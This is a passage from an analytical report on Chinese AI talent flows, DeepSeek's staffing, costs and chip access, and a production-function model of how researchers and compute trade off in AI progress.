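More recent reports describe larger movements. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal wrote about a "reverse brain drain", according to Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026). The Financial Times counted more than 30 AI researchers who had left the United States for China within 12 months, according to Index.vn's *China's AI talent returns from the United States*.

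The newspaper's count of thirty departures doesn't by itself show that departures have sped up. If 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have Chinese first degrees, there are about 3,000 such researchers. At the old rate of ten departures per hundred over six years, or about 1.7% a year, about 50 of them would leave for China annually. The newspaper probably counted only people prominent enough to be noticed, in which case the real number is higher.

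### Whether returns come late

The 87% may not last, partly because researchers may go home later in their careers. The China Research Collective grouped researchers by the year they finished their doctorates. Its analysis, published in China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, suggests that those who studied abroad tend to return seven to ten years after finishing. A meaningful share of the older groups have returned, while many in the younger groups are still postdocs or in their first jobs.

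If this is right, the number of researchers returning to China should rise several times over in the early 2030s, even if each person is no more likely to go back than before. The 2015 group has only 164 people, and most of those who return would have done so between 2022 and 2025. The 2023 group has about 1,300 people, and most of its returns would come between 2030 and 2033.

The ten returns by 2025 in the 87-of-100 study could be an early count, at least for the youngest members of the sample. Someone who was a doctoral student in 2019 and finished in 2022 wouldn't reach the seven-year mark until 2029.

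The evidence for the delay is weak, though. The analysis appears to compare where people of different ages are now, without following anyone over time. People who graduated in 2010 may have returned in larger numbers because China recruited that generation heavily, in which case today's graduates may not return at the same rate when they reach that age.

The sample could also produce the pattern by itself. It includes only people who published at one of three top conferences between 2020 and 2025. Professors in China have strong reasons to keep publishing, while senior staff at Google or OpenAI often stop. Suppose 100 people finished doctorates in America in 2010, and 20 of them became professors in China. If all 20 still publish but only 20 of the other 80 do, the data will show half the group back in China when the true share is a fifth. The distortion would be much smaller for a group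 that finished in 2023, because nearly everyone in it has a recent paper. The sample is also limited to "Chinese-affiliated" researchers, which may exclude some who have spent their whole careers abroad.

DeepSeek's staff don't fit the theory either. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the Hoover Institution found that length of stay was a weak predictor of whether they went back. For now, the delay justifies repeating Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up in 2029 or 2030, but it isn't a good basis for forecasting a wave of returns.

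### What returnees bring

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, is the returnee people mention most often. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015, and as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon he was a lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars since he founded it in 2023. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, American start-ups that use Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi often say that closed American models don't offer the same combination of performance and low cost.

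One of Yang's best-known papers, *Transformer-XL* (2019), gave language models a way to carry information from one stretch of text to the next, so they could use much longer passages. Handling long texts later became one of Moonshot's specialties. Yang was joint lead author with Zihang Dai, who had also gone from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon. Dai stayed in America and helped found xAI the same year Yang founded Moonshot. The two had nearly the same training and had written some of the same papers, so counting degrees could not have predicted which of them would end up building models for America and which for China.

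As a doctoral student at Princeton, Yao Shunyu led the work on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Many of today's AI agents build on this method. Yao then worked at OpenAI, and Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in late 2025, when he was in his twenties.

Awesome Capital's *China may move toward US path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Yao as saying in June 2026 that his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at or above human level.) CNBC saw this as a sign that returnees bring American ambitions with them. Chinese companies had mostly concentrated on applying AI in factories and consumer products, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, once predicted that AGI would take until at least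 2034. But the goal wasn't new to China. Tsinghua and Z.ai had named their January summit, where Yao was a guest, AGI-Next, so he may have changed Tencent's aims more than the country's.

Wu Yonghui moved later in his career than either of them. After about 17 years at Google, where he led Google Translate's switch to neural networks in 2016, he left Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. Someone in his position also knows how a very large research organization allocates its people and chips.

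China never had trouble getting the published part of a returnee's knowledge. Since 2018, researchers in the United States and China have written more papers together than those of any other two countries, according to an analysis by the research company alphaXiv that Metz and Tan cite. Microsoft alone has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta on at least 28. Someone like Wu or Yao is therefore valuable mostly for their judgment, unpublished experience, and ability to recruit other good people. Yao left OpenAI in 2025, and what he knew then about its training methods is presumably worth less each month, though his sense of which problems to work on should last longer.

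None of the three moved seven to ten years after a doctorate. Yang founded Moonshot after about four years, and Yao left OpenAI after one or two. Wu had been at Google for 17 years. Three famous cases can't refute a statistical pattern, but the people who matter most to Chinese labs don't seem to move at any particular point in their careers.

Academics have been moving too. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants and left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. He will probably affect Chinese frontier models less directly than Wu or Yao, mainly through the students he trains. The newspaper chose the ten because their stories were interesting, and most of them work outside AI.

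### Why they go and why they stay

Researchers often mention that they can now do work in China that used to require moving to America. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that China had very few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but lots by 2025.

Others leave because they want to lead. Academics who left the United States and Britain for China in 2026 complained of too little funding and too few chances for Chinese scientists to lead projects, according to the South China Morning Post. Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who left MIT for Peking University, was supervising doctoral students 18 months after earning his doctorate, whereas most academics wait eight to ten years. In *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Skillen quotes a researcher named Lee on the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers that keep Asian employees out of senior jobs in America.

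Pay is harder to assess because reports conflict. Ma calls compensation at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Headhunters in Beijing likewise tell Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI that they can earn Silicon Valley money without the headaches. But Skillen reports that Silicon Valley packages are frequently double or triple those at China's big technology companies. All of this could be true if Chinese companies match American offers for the few people they want most and pay everyone else less. Pay would then do little to discourage top researchers from returning, but would still keep many ordinary engineers in California.

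Some people return to China for family reasons. ICAS's *Coming Home*, an article about Chinese chip engineers who left American companies, points out that many of them are only children with aging parents. The oldest members of the one-child generation are only now starting to face this, so family should become a stronger reason to return over the next two decades, whatever either government does. If returns do come late, this might be part of the reason. AI researchers are mostly younger than the chip engineers in the article, and their parents may not need them for some years.

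Visa problems make this worse. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers avoid leaving the United States because they fear that officials won't let them back in. Someone with an ill father in Chengdu may then have to choose between keeping a job in California and visiting him.

Chinese-born researchers who feel uncomfortable in America don't always return to China. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu, not the one at Tencent, left Anthropic in 2025, in part because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He wrote that he strongly disagreed with these statements and saw no way to stay, though he believed most of his colleagues would disagree with them too. He stayed in the United States and joined Google.

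Life in China has drawbacks as well. Lee told Skillen that academics there face unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints and that some returnees lose their international collaborators. For people who train models, the chip shortage is another obvious drawback. Published reasons rarely include it, perhaps because reporters mostly interview those who decided to go. The 87 who stayed could say more about it, but Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where they work and didn't ask them why they stayed.

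### A few returnees and the many who never leave

A 10% return rate could understate what China gained, because the ten who went back got important jobs. Two founded companies, two took leading AI roles at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed had founded companies, so returnees were about six times as likely to do so, though the numbers are so small that one more founder in either group would change the ratio a lot. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Returnees may be unusually able, or people may move back only when offered a senior job.

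Research on scientists in general suggests that returnees also improve their colleagues' work. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, looked at local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% gain in the quality of these scientists' research. The association was weaker among local scientists as a whole.

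An effect of that size from a single person is surprising. The analysis controls for how strong each institution already was, but an institution about to improve because of a new budget or an ambitious dean would also find it easier to attract returnees. The gain should be smaller at the leading AI labs, because ByteDance already has plenty of people with foreign experience, while a university department may have had none. Even so, if a few hundred people make most of the important decisions at Chinese labs, a few dozen well-chosen returnees could matter more than their share of the workforce suggests.

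The number of researchers in China depends much less on established researchers returning than on where newer ones choose to work. In 2019, 37% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones. By 2025, the share in China was 69%. If a tenth of those in America moved to China, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, China's share would rise from 37% to only about 43%. Most of the remaining increase must come from newer researchers who either never left or went home soon after their studies.

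The Economist's data, as reported by City AM, help separate these two groups. About three-fifths of leading researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, and nearly 70% were there in 2025. If almost everyone who did graduate work in China also stayed to work, then a little over a fifth of those who went abroad (eight or nine in 40) have come back. That is about twice the rate for Sheehan and Zhuang's settled researchers and somewhat below the 30% that a doctoral student in Texas estimated for people around them. It also means that for every researcher who returned from study abroad, about seven did their graduate work in China.

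The next cohorts may be even less likely to leave China. The share of Tsinghua's engineering students who applied to American doctoral programs fell from 50% to 20% after the pandemic, according to the Financial Times report that Index.vn summarizes. Tsinghua produces more NeurIPS authors than any other university, so the drop matters more than a similar one elsewhere would. Enrollment may not fall as much, because the best American programs turn away most applicants and could probably fill the same number of places from a smaller pool, though with fewer outstanding students to choose from.

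As fewer Chinese researchers leave, Chinese labs gain staff, but they will eventually have fewer people to recruit from abroad. Yang and Yao learned some of what they know at American universities, and Yao and Wu also learned from working at American companies with far more chips than any Chinese lab. A student who stays in Beijing for her doctorate and then joins Moonshot will be useful there years earlier than someone who goes to Princeton first. But she won't have seen how OpenAI runs its experiments, so Moonshot will have to learn that some other way.

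## DeepSeek's team and what its success shows

DeepSeek is the usual example of what researchers who stayed in China can achieve. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When its R1 model became famous in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. Whether DeepSeek shows that talent can replace chips depends on who its researchers are and how many chips they had.

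### Two studies of the authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone credited on the five main papers DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAlex, a free catalog of research papers, had profiles for 211 of the 223 authors and listed where 201 of them had worked or studied. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published Zegart and Johnston's update, which adds the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models.

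| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The percentages leave out authors with no known affiliation, who grew from 10% of the total in the first study to 24% in the second. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no affiliation averaged only four publications each, so they were probably junior. If most of the 85 unknown authors in the second study are also recent Chinese graduates, the share who never left China is well above 53.5%, and it would be 65% if all of them were.

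The V3 paper lists 197 authors. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, and nearly all the others labeled data or handled business and compliance.

DeepSeek's core researchers appear to have more foreign experience than their colleagues. Thirty-one researchers, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, worked on every paper. In 2025, 14 of them were listed with foreign affiliations, 14 without and three as unknown. In the 2026 update, only ten have purely Chinese careers, so if those three are still unknown, 18 now have a foreign affiliation on record. One might conclude that DeepSeek relies on foreign training for its most important roles.

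But if 31 people had signed all five papers in 2025 and 31 had signed all seven in 2026, they should be the same people, because anyone who worked on all seven must also have worked on the first five. Yet four fewer of them now have purely Chinese careers. It is more likely that their database records changed than that four people who were busy building DeepSeek's models also took posts abroad that year.

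### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex reconstructs careers from the papers published under a name. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters, and if the software mistakes two of them for one person, it combines their careers. The methods section of the 2025 study describes scripts that traced each author's institutions over time, but it mentions no step for distinguishing people with the same name.

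College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University* provides a check because its author looked up DeepSeek's core contributors by hand, using their personal sites, LinkedIn pages and Google Scholar profiles. The two accounts often conflict.

| Author | Career according to Zegart and Johnston | Background according to College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optics | First degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, doctorate at Tsinghua |
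| Daya Guo | Stays at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York and Microsoft Research in Britain | First degree and doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, the latter in a joint program with Microsoft's Beijing lab |
| Dejian Yang | Posts at the drug research company Pharmaron in Britain and a university in Sydney | Member of a software laboratory at Beihang University |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Started in the United States | First degree and master's at Peking University |
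| Liang Wenfeng | Repeated moves between China and the United States | Both degrees at Zhejiang University |

A list of degrees can miss a few months as a visiting student, so some of the foreign stays may be real. It's harder to believe that an AI engineer from Beihang worked for a British drug company. The study's 65 American institutions include at least ten hospitals, medical centers and drug companies, such as Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. They also include ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes the copyright licenses that many papers carry. The software probably mistook small print in a paper for a researcher's employer.

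The publication counts are suspicious too. According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, more than 70% of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of DeepSeek's models were under 30, and more than 70% had no doctorate. In OpenAlex, DeepSeek authors have a median of 24 publications and a mean of 61. The two groups aren't identical, but few people under 30 without a doctorate have published that much.

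Mistakes of this kind mostly attribute foreign careers to people who never left China, so DeepSeek's team is probably more homegrown than the Hoover studies suggest. College Towns found where 12 of R1's 18 core contributors had studied. All 12 had studied only in China, counting Hong Kong, and at least seven had doctorates. OpenAlex can also miss time spent abroad, such as a master's degree at Stanford during which the student published nothing.

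DeepSeek's team had some American help through Microsoft's lab in Beijing. Guo did his doctorate jointly with the lab, Xie was an intern there, and several of its researchers advised or worked with people who later joined DeepSeek. Researchers who have spent their entire careers in China may therefore still have trained at an American company.

The same errors weaken the claim that authors with American experience are DeepSeek's most accomplished. The 80 authors in this group average 4,108 citations, but a record that merges two people combines their citations and their affiliations. Authors listed with an American affiliation would therefore tend to have more citations even if American training made no difference.

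Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people. In 2025, the Key Team had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people who wrote a document on OpenAI's o1 model. However, this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's whole author list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's. It has since risen to 681, partly because other researchers cite DeepSeek's own papers so often. Everyone who signed the R1 paper gets credit for its citations, including people who labeled data.

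The update found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers go home, because the sample includes only people who worked on a paper for a Chinese company. A Tsinghua graduate who joined Google and stayed in California would not appear in it. The 70.3% figure therefore doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of the 100 researchers in their sample stayed in America. The finding that longer stays in America didn't make people less likely to return has the same problem, and it is based on only 13 people who stayed five years or more.

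### Hiring and organization

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said his staff were mostly recent graduates of top Chinese universities and doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year. He said nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. He thought that the world's top 50 AI experts might not be in China, but that DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

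DeepSeek deliberately preferred new graduates and its own interns, and before 2025 it hired almost no one with previous industry experience. Liang said in 2023 that companies with short-term goals are right to hire experienced people (Fortune, 2025), but DeepSeek had longer-term goals.

Liang says he looks for passion and curiosity, and young researchers may well care more about hard problems than money, but DeepSeek also pays well. An insider told 36Kr that its salaries match or exceed what ByteDance offers researchers, according to KrASIA. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by College Towns, put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in early 2025 and reported that the company had allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

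Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for saving memory, began with a young researcher who studied how the attention mechanism had developed over the years and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work. An AI researcher told 36Kr that most managers would have stopped such a project at the start for lack of confidence. DeepSeek seems to be an exception to the shortage of risk-takers that Tencent's Yao Shunyu complained about.

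In 2024, anyone at DeepSeek could use its training chips without asking for approval. This policy is only practical for a company with plenty of chips per person. DeepSeek had few chips for a company competing with OpenAI, but its staff was also small. High-Flyer owned 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, or about 65 for each of DeepSeek's 150 employees, though the fund may have needed some of them for trading.

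The most recent account of how DeepSeek works is a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which leaked in July 2026. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript, but that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the coverage of his comments to investors. This suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

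According to the transcript, DeepSeek tries to keep assigned work to half of each employee's time and lets people do whatever they want with the rest. They rarely work overtime and have no performance targets. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, quotes Liang as saying that people can't do research if the company pushes them too hard. Liang also said that DeepSeek keeps the workload down by taking on very few projects. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that employees get support for their own projects as long as compute is available. That sounds less generous than the free access of 2024, but the difference may only be in the wording.

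Liang told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data, according to a translation by The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works. He said high-quality labels cost as much in China as in America, and DeepSeek couldn't afford to buy as many as its American rivals do. Later in the meeting, he said the real bottleneck was time, not money or chips, and that China would have largely solved the problem within a year. Either way, some of China's most capable AI researchers were spending their time on work that American labs can more easily pay others to do.

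### Who has left

DeepSeek loses people as well. College Towns lists six contributors to R1 who had left by the time the R1 paper appeared in January 2025. One of them, Luo Fuli, belongs to the 31-person Key Team. In November 2025 she announced that she had joined Xiaomi, a phone and car maker that trains its own models.

DeepSeek still credits people who have left, so the steady size of the Key Team doesn't prove that its members still work there. A team can also lose a lot through a few departures. In 2024 Liang said that anyone could copy DeepSeek's published methods, and that its real protection was its team and the know-how they had built up together. Someone who leaves for Xiaomi takes part of that know-how with them, which hurts DeepSeek but spreads knowledge among Chinese labs.

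Liang doesn't seem very worried about finding replacements. He told investors that talent shortages in a new industry usually last two or three years, until enough people have trained for the work, and that the AI shortage had already eased greatly. He was talking about the whole industry, and may feel differently about the few people whose judgment DeepSeek depends on most.

### What V3 cost

R1's fame owed much to the claim that DeepSeek had trained V3, the model it was built on, for less than $6 million. According to V3's technical report, training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Renting such a chip cost about $2 an hour, so the total comes to a little under $6 million. A cluster of 2,000 H800s would need about two months to do this training.

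DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only the final training run. It left out salaries, data and earlier experiments, including failed ones. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. By that estimate, the final run accounted for about 1% of compute costs.

Neither figure is exactly the cost of V3. The chips DeepSeek bought for V3 could also train R1 and later models, so their full price shouldn't be assigned to a single model. The smaller figure is roughly what another lab would spend to repeat the run if it already had the method, the data and the chips. The larger one is a better guide to what it takes to develop such a model in the first place.

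Even so, the final run was impressively cheap, partly because little went wrong. According to the technical report, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the training. An experienced team can save a lot of compute by avoiding such setbacks, without inventing anything.

### How V3 saves compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token. Its design is a mixture of experts, an older idea that DeepSeek refined. Each layer that uses this design contains many small networks called experts. A component called a router scores how well each expert suits the token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. This lets the model store what it has learned in all 671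 billion parameters, while the computation for each token depends mainly on the 37 billion in use.

The earlier V2 model used the same approach and multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than the company's previous model and could generate text almost six times as fast. The previous model used all of its 67 billion parameters for every token.

A mixture of experts wastes chips if the router has favorites. The experts sit on different chips, so when too many tokens go to the same few, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the model then has to balance predicting text well against spreading out the work. V3 mostly avoids this conflict by choosing the experts with the highest values of

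$$s_i + b_i$$

where $s_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$ and $b_i$ is a small correction. After each training step, the system lowers $b_i$ for experts that had too much work and raises it for those that had too little. The correction affects only which experts the router chooses, while the weight of each answer still depends on $s_i$.

Suppose the model has one more expert to pick for a token. Expert A has a score of 0.60 but has been receiving too many tokens, so its correction is −0.05. Expert B has a score of 0.57 and a correction of +0.02. The model picks B because its corrected score is 0.59 and A's is 0.55, even though A suited the token slightly better. This loses a little accuracy on that token, but no chip has to wait for the one that holds A.

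Such methods save compute, but they don't show that DeepSeek was ahead of American labs. In July 2024, Liang thought the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best in the world to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to their models learning less from the same data. If he was right, DeepSeek's innovations were at least partly a way for it to catch up, as the AI Futures Project would expect.

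By 2026 he was more confident, at least in front of investors. He told them DeepSeek probably had a lasting cost advantage, because American labs don't have to economize and so never become as good at it. But being cheap to run is different from being capable, and he didn't claim China had a structural advantage beyond cost and products.

### Chips from before the controls, and after

High-Flyer was the only Chinese company outside the tech giants with 10,000 A100s. It presumably bought them before the export controls of October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with those controls. The US banned exports of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

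DeepSeek may have had far more chips than its 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk reports that Patel's best guess as an outsider is that it had over 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the much weaker H20. If all 50,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would have about 15 times the computing power of the A100s, but the advantage would be smaller if many were H20s. Even the A100s alone, which nobody disputes, make DeepSeek a poor example of talent succeeding without chips.

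DeepSeek's statements suggest that compute has become a bigger problem since then. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company noted a "distinct divergence" between open and closed models, according to Tufts University. Liang had no plans to raise money in 2024, but in 2026 he raised $7 billion from investors. DeepSeek then sought further funding, partly to pay for more computing capacity.

Some of that capacity comes from Huawei. In the leaked transcript, Liang says Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. That is about a seventh as many chips as Huawei has at its Horinger data center, though the chips there are a different model. Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips but gave few details. ChinaTalk reports that investors asked more questions about this than about anything else. They had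 reason to ask, since in July 2026 people in the Chinese industry described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Liang also told the investors that other companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support China's chip industry. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek has been getting around export controls, even though it is the company people most often cite as proof that talent can overcome them.

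### Talent, chips and copying

In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI offered a less flattering explanation for DeepSeek's success, alleging that DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's intellectual property to build its models and had continued to do so over the past year. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property to Train its Own* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), summarizes the memo. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and FDD is a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China.

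Distillation could explain some of what DeepSeek's models can do, but not their low cost. DeepSeek's engineers had to work out how to compress a model's memory and spread work evenly across hundreds of expert subnetworks, because ChatGPT's answers don't show how to do either.

Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese companies gives the best evidence that its people mattered. ByteDance and Baidu had thousands of employees, and ByteDance almost certainly had more chips, yet neither produced anything with R1's impact in early 2025. DeepSeek must have used its resources better. It was able to because it had no large existing business to serve and could put nearly everything into research. It also had more A100s than any other Chinese start-up, so good researchers with fewer chips might not have done the same.

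DeepSeek's success is less informative about the size of China's research workforce. V3 had 148 researchers and engineers, equal to about 1.4% of the roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors working in China. A country with a tenth as many top researchers could still staff several teams of this size. A larger pool helps a lab like DeepSeek find exceptional people, but it doesn't give them more chips. It may spread the chips more thinly if those people start rival companies. Liang complained to investors that America has perhaps three companies building foundation models while China has far too many, all doing the same work with divided resources.

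Liang also gave investors a reason to think that more researchers could help. DeepSeek's main research goal is continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after training. Nobody has found a method that works, and he said that looking for one takes many people thinking about the problem but very few chips. That may be true of the search, but developing an idea can take more computing power. Multi-head latent attention began as one person's idea, and making it work took a team, several months and DeepSeek's training cluster.

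## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Liang thinks more people could speed up DeepSeek's search for continual learning without many more chips, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra researchers add little to AI research unless their lab also gets more chips. Little data shows who is right, but economists have a standard way to model this kind of disagreement.

### A formula for research speed

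A production function is a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. A simple one for AI research is

$$P = L^a \times C^{1-a}$$

where $P$ is the speed of algorithmic progress, $L$ is research labor and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, says how much labor matters. If $a$ is 0.5, a lab with four times as many researchers as its rival and the same chips makes progress twice as fast, and so does a lab with four times the chips and the same staff. Doubling both inputs always doubles the speed.

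As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useless if nobody has an idea worth testing. How tightly the two inputs limit each other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If chips become 10% more expensive relative to researchers, a sensible lab will use more researchers per chip. The ratio rises by about 10% if the elasticity is 1, as the formula above assumes, and by about 20% if it is 2.

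If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab with few chips can get by if it has enough good researchers. Below 1, they are complements, like trucks and drivers. A company with ten trucks gains a lot from its tenth driver and very little from its thirtieth. In the same way, a fixed number of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers a lab has. At an elasticity of zero, researchers beyond what the chips can support add nothing.

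### What a talent advantage would be worth

This calculation is illustrative, and nobody has measured its inputs. The AI Futures Project estimated that 1,000 times the talent would make research 25 times as fast. In the formula, this means $1000^a = 25$, so $a$ is about 0.47. Doubling the talent would then make research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make research about 1.9 times as fast.

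Those gains look small next to a factor of 25, but so does the gain from America's advantage in compute. The Project estimates that America has five times as much compute as China, which would make its research 2.4 times as fast. It expects America's leading project to have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, which would make research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. So if China had four times the talent and pooled its chips as the Project assumes, it would do research faster than America. The Project's estimate of 25 therefore doesn't support its claim that talent can't matter much. To support that claim, the Project would need one of its other arguments, such as that secrets leak, or evidence that China's talent advantage is less than fourfold.

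The advantage is probably smaller. By Carnegie's count, China has 1.2 times as many elite researchers as America, which would make research about 9% faster. Digital Science's ratio of 3.6 would make it 80% faster, but most of the people it counts don't work on frontier models. Comparing a whole country's researchers with one lab's chips is also misleading. DeepSeek's V3 had 148 researchers and engineers, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had 483 contributors of all kinds, so a leading Chinese lab may have no more researchers than its American rival. If the two labs have equal staff and the American one has 3.5 times the compute, as Parrack estimates, the American lab makes progress twice as fast. The Chinese lab would need about four times as much research labor to keep up.

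Other guesses put $a$ a little higher. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a note guessing that AI research as a whole would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which implies an $a$ of 0.55. Tadepalli uses the same value, taken from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The two guesses may not be independent.

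Company budgets suggest a lower value. Under the formula, a lab gets the most from its research budget by spending the share $a$ of it on people. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor, so if all that compute went to research, $a$ would be 0.14. But some of that compute serves customers and trains the models OpenAI releases. If half goes to experiments, $a$ is 0.25. A lab that can't find enough people worth hiring will also spend less on labor than the formula implies, so the true value could be higher.

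| Value of $a$ | Basis | Speed from 2× talent | Speed from 4× talent | Speed from 3.5× compute | Speed from 5× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | OpenAI's budget, all compute | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | OpenAI's budget, half the compute | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.47 | AI Futures Project | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.55 | METR and Tadepalli | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

A fourfold talent advantage roughly cancels a 3.5-fold compute advantage with the higher values, but falls far short with the lower ones. A twofold talent advantage isn't enough in any row.

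The formula fits *AI 2027*'s comparison of two fictional companies, DeepCent and OpenBrain, better than its estimate of how much AI programmers speed up research. In August 2027 DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses at about half its pace. If the two differed only in compute for experiments, the formula would put DeepCent at 69% of OpenBrain's pace. But by then AI systems do most of the research, so half the chips also means half the researchers, and the formula gives exactly half. OpenBrain's 50,000 AI programmers, at 30 times human speed, do the work of 1.5 million people. Even if the company already had 10,000 human programmers, the formula predicts that the AI programmers would make its research ten times as fast, compared with four times in the scenario. The forecasters evidently think that programmers without research judgment run into limits sooner than full researchers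 would.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the size of the final training run. A lab with more chips can also make that run larger, so it would build a better model even if its methods were no better than anyone else's. The table therefore understates how much the American labs gain from their chips.

A national headcount probably overstates what a large number of researchers can contribute, because they duplicate each other's work. Ten labs that each develop their own way to save memory don't make ten times the progress of one. Liang makes this complaint about China's many competing companies. Researchers spread across them are therefore worth less than the same number in one well-run lab.

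Good researchers also contribute in ways the formula doesn't count as labor. If one lab's researchers choose experiments that are twice as informative as a rival's, the effect is the same as doubling $C$. With $a$ at 0.47, that makes progress 1.4 times as fast with no additional chips or employees. Liang's claim that DeepSeek succeeds by economizing is mostly about this kind of advantage.

If labor and compute are complements, the first doublings of talent add more speed than later ones. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is two-thirds and the formula is adjusted so that 1,000 times the talent still gives 25 times the speed, twice the talent gives 1.7 times the speed and four times gives 2.9, but no amount of talent gives more than about 33. At 1,000 times the talent, most of the extra researchers are waiting for chips. Someone who believes the Project's estimate should therefore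 expect a modest talent advantage to matter more if they also believe compute is a hard bottleneck, at least for a lab with as many chips per researcher as an American one. A Chinese lab with fewer chips per researcher is already closer to its ceiling and would gain less from new hires.

### The attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI labs did. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A large resulting increase in compute per employee would mean that the two inputs are good substitutes, while little change would mean that they are complements.

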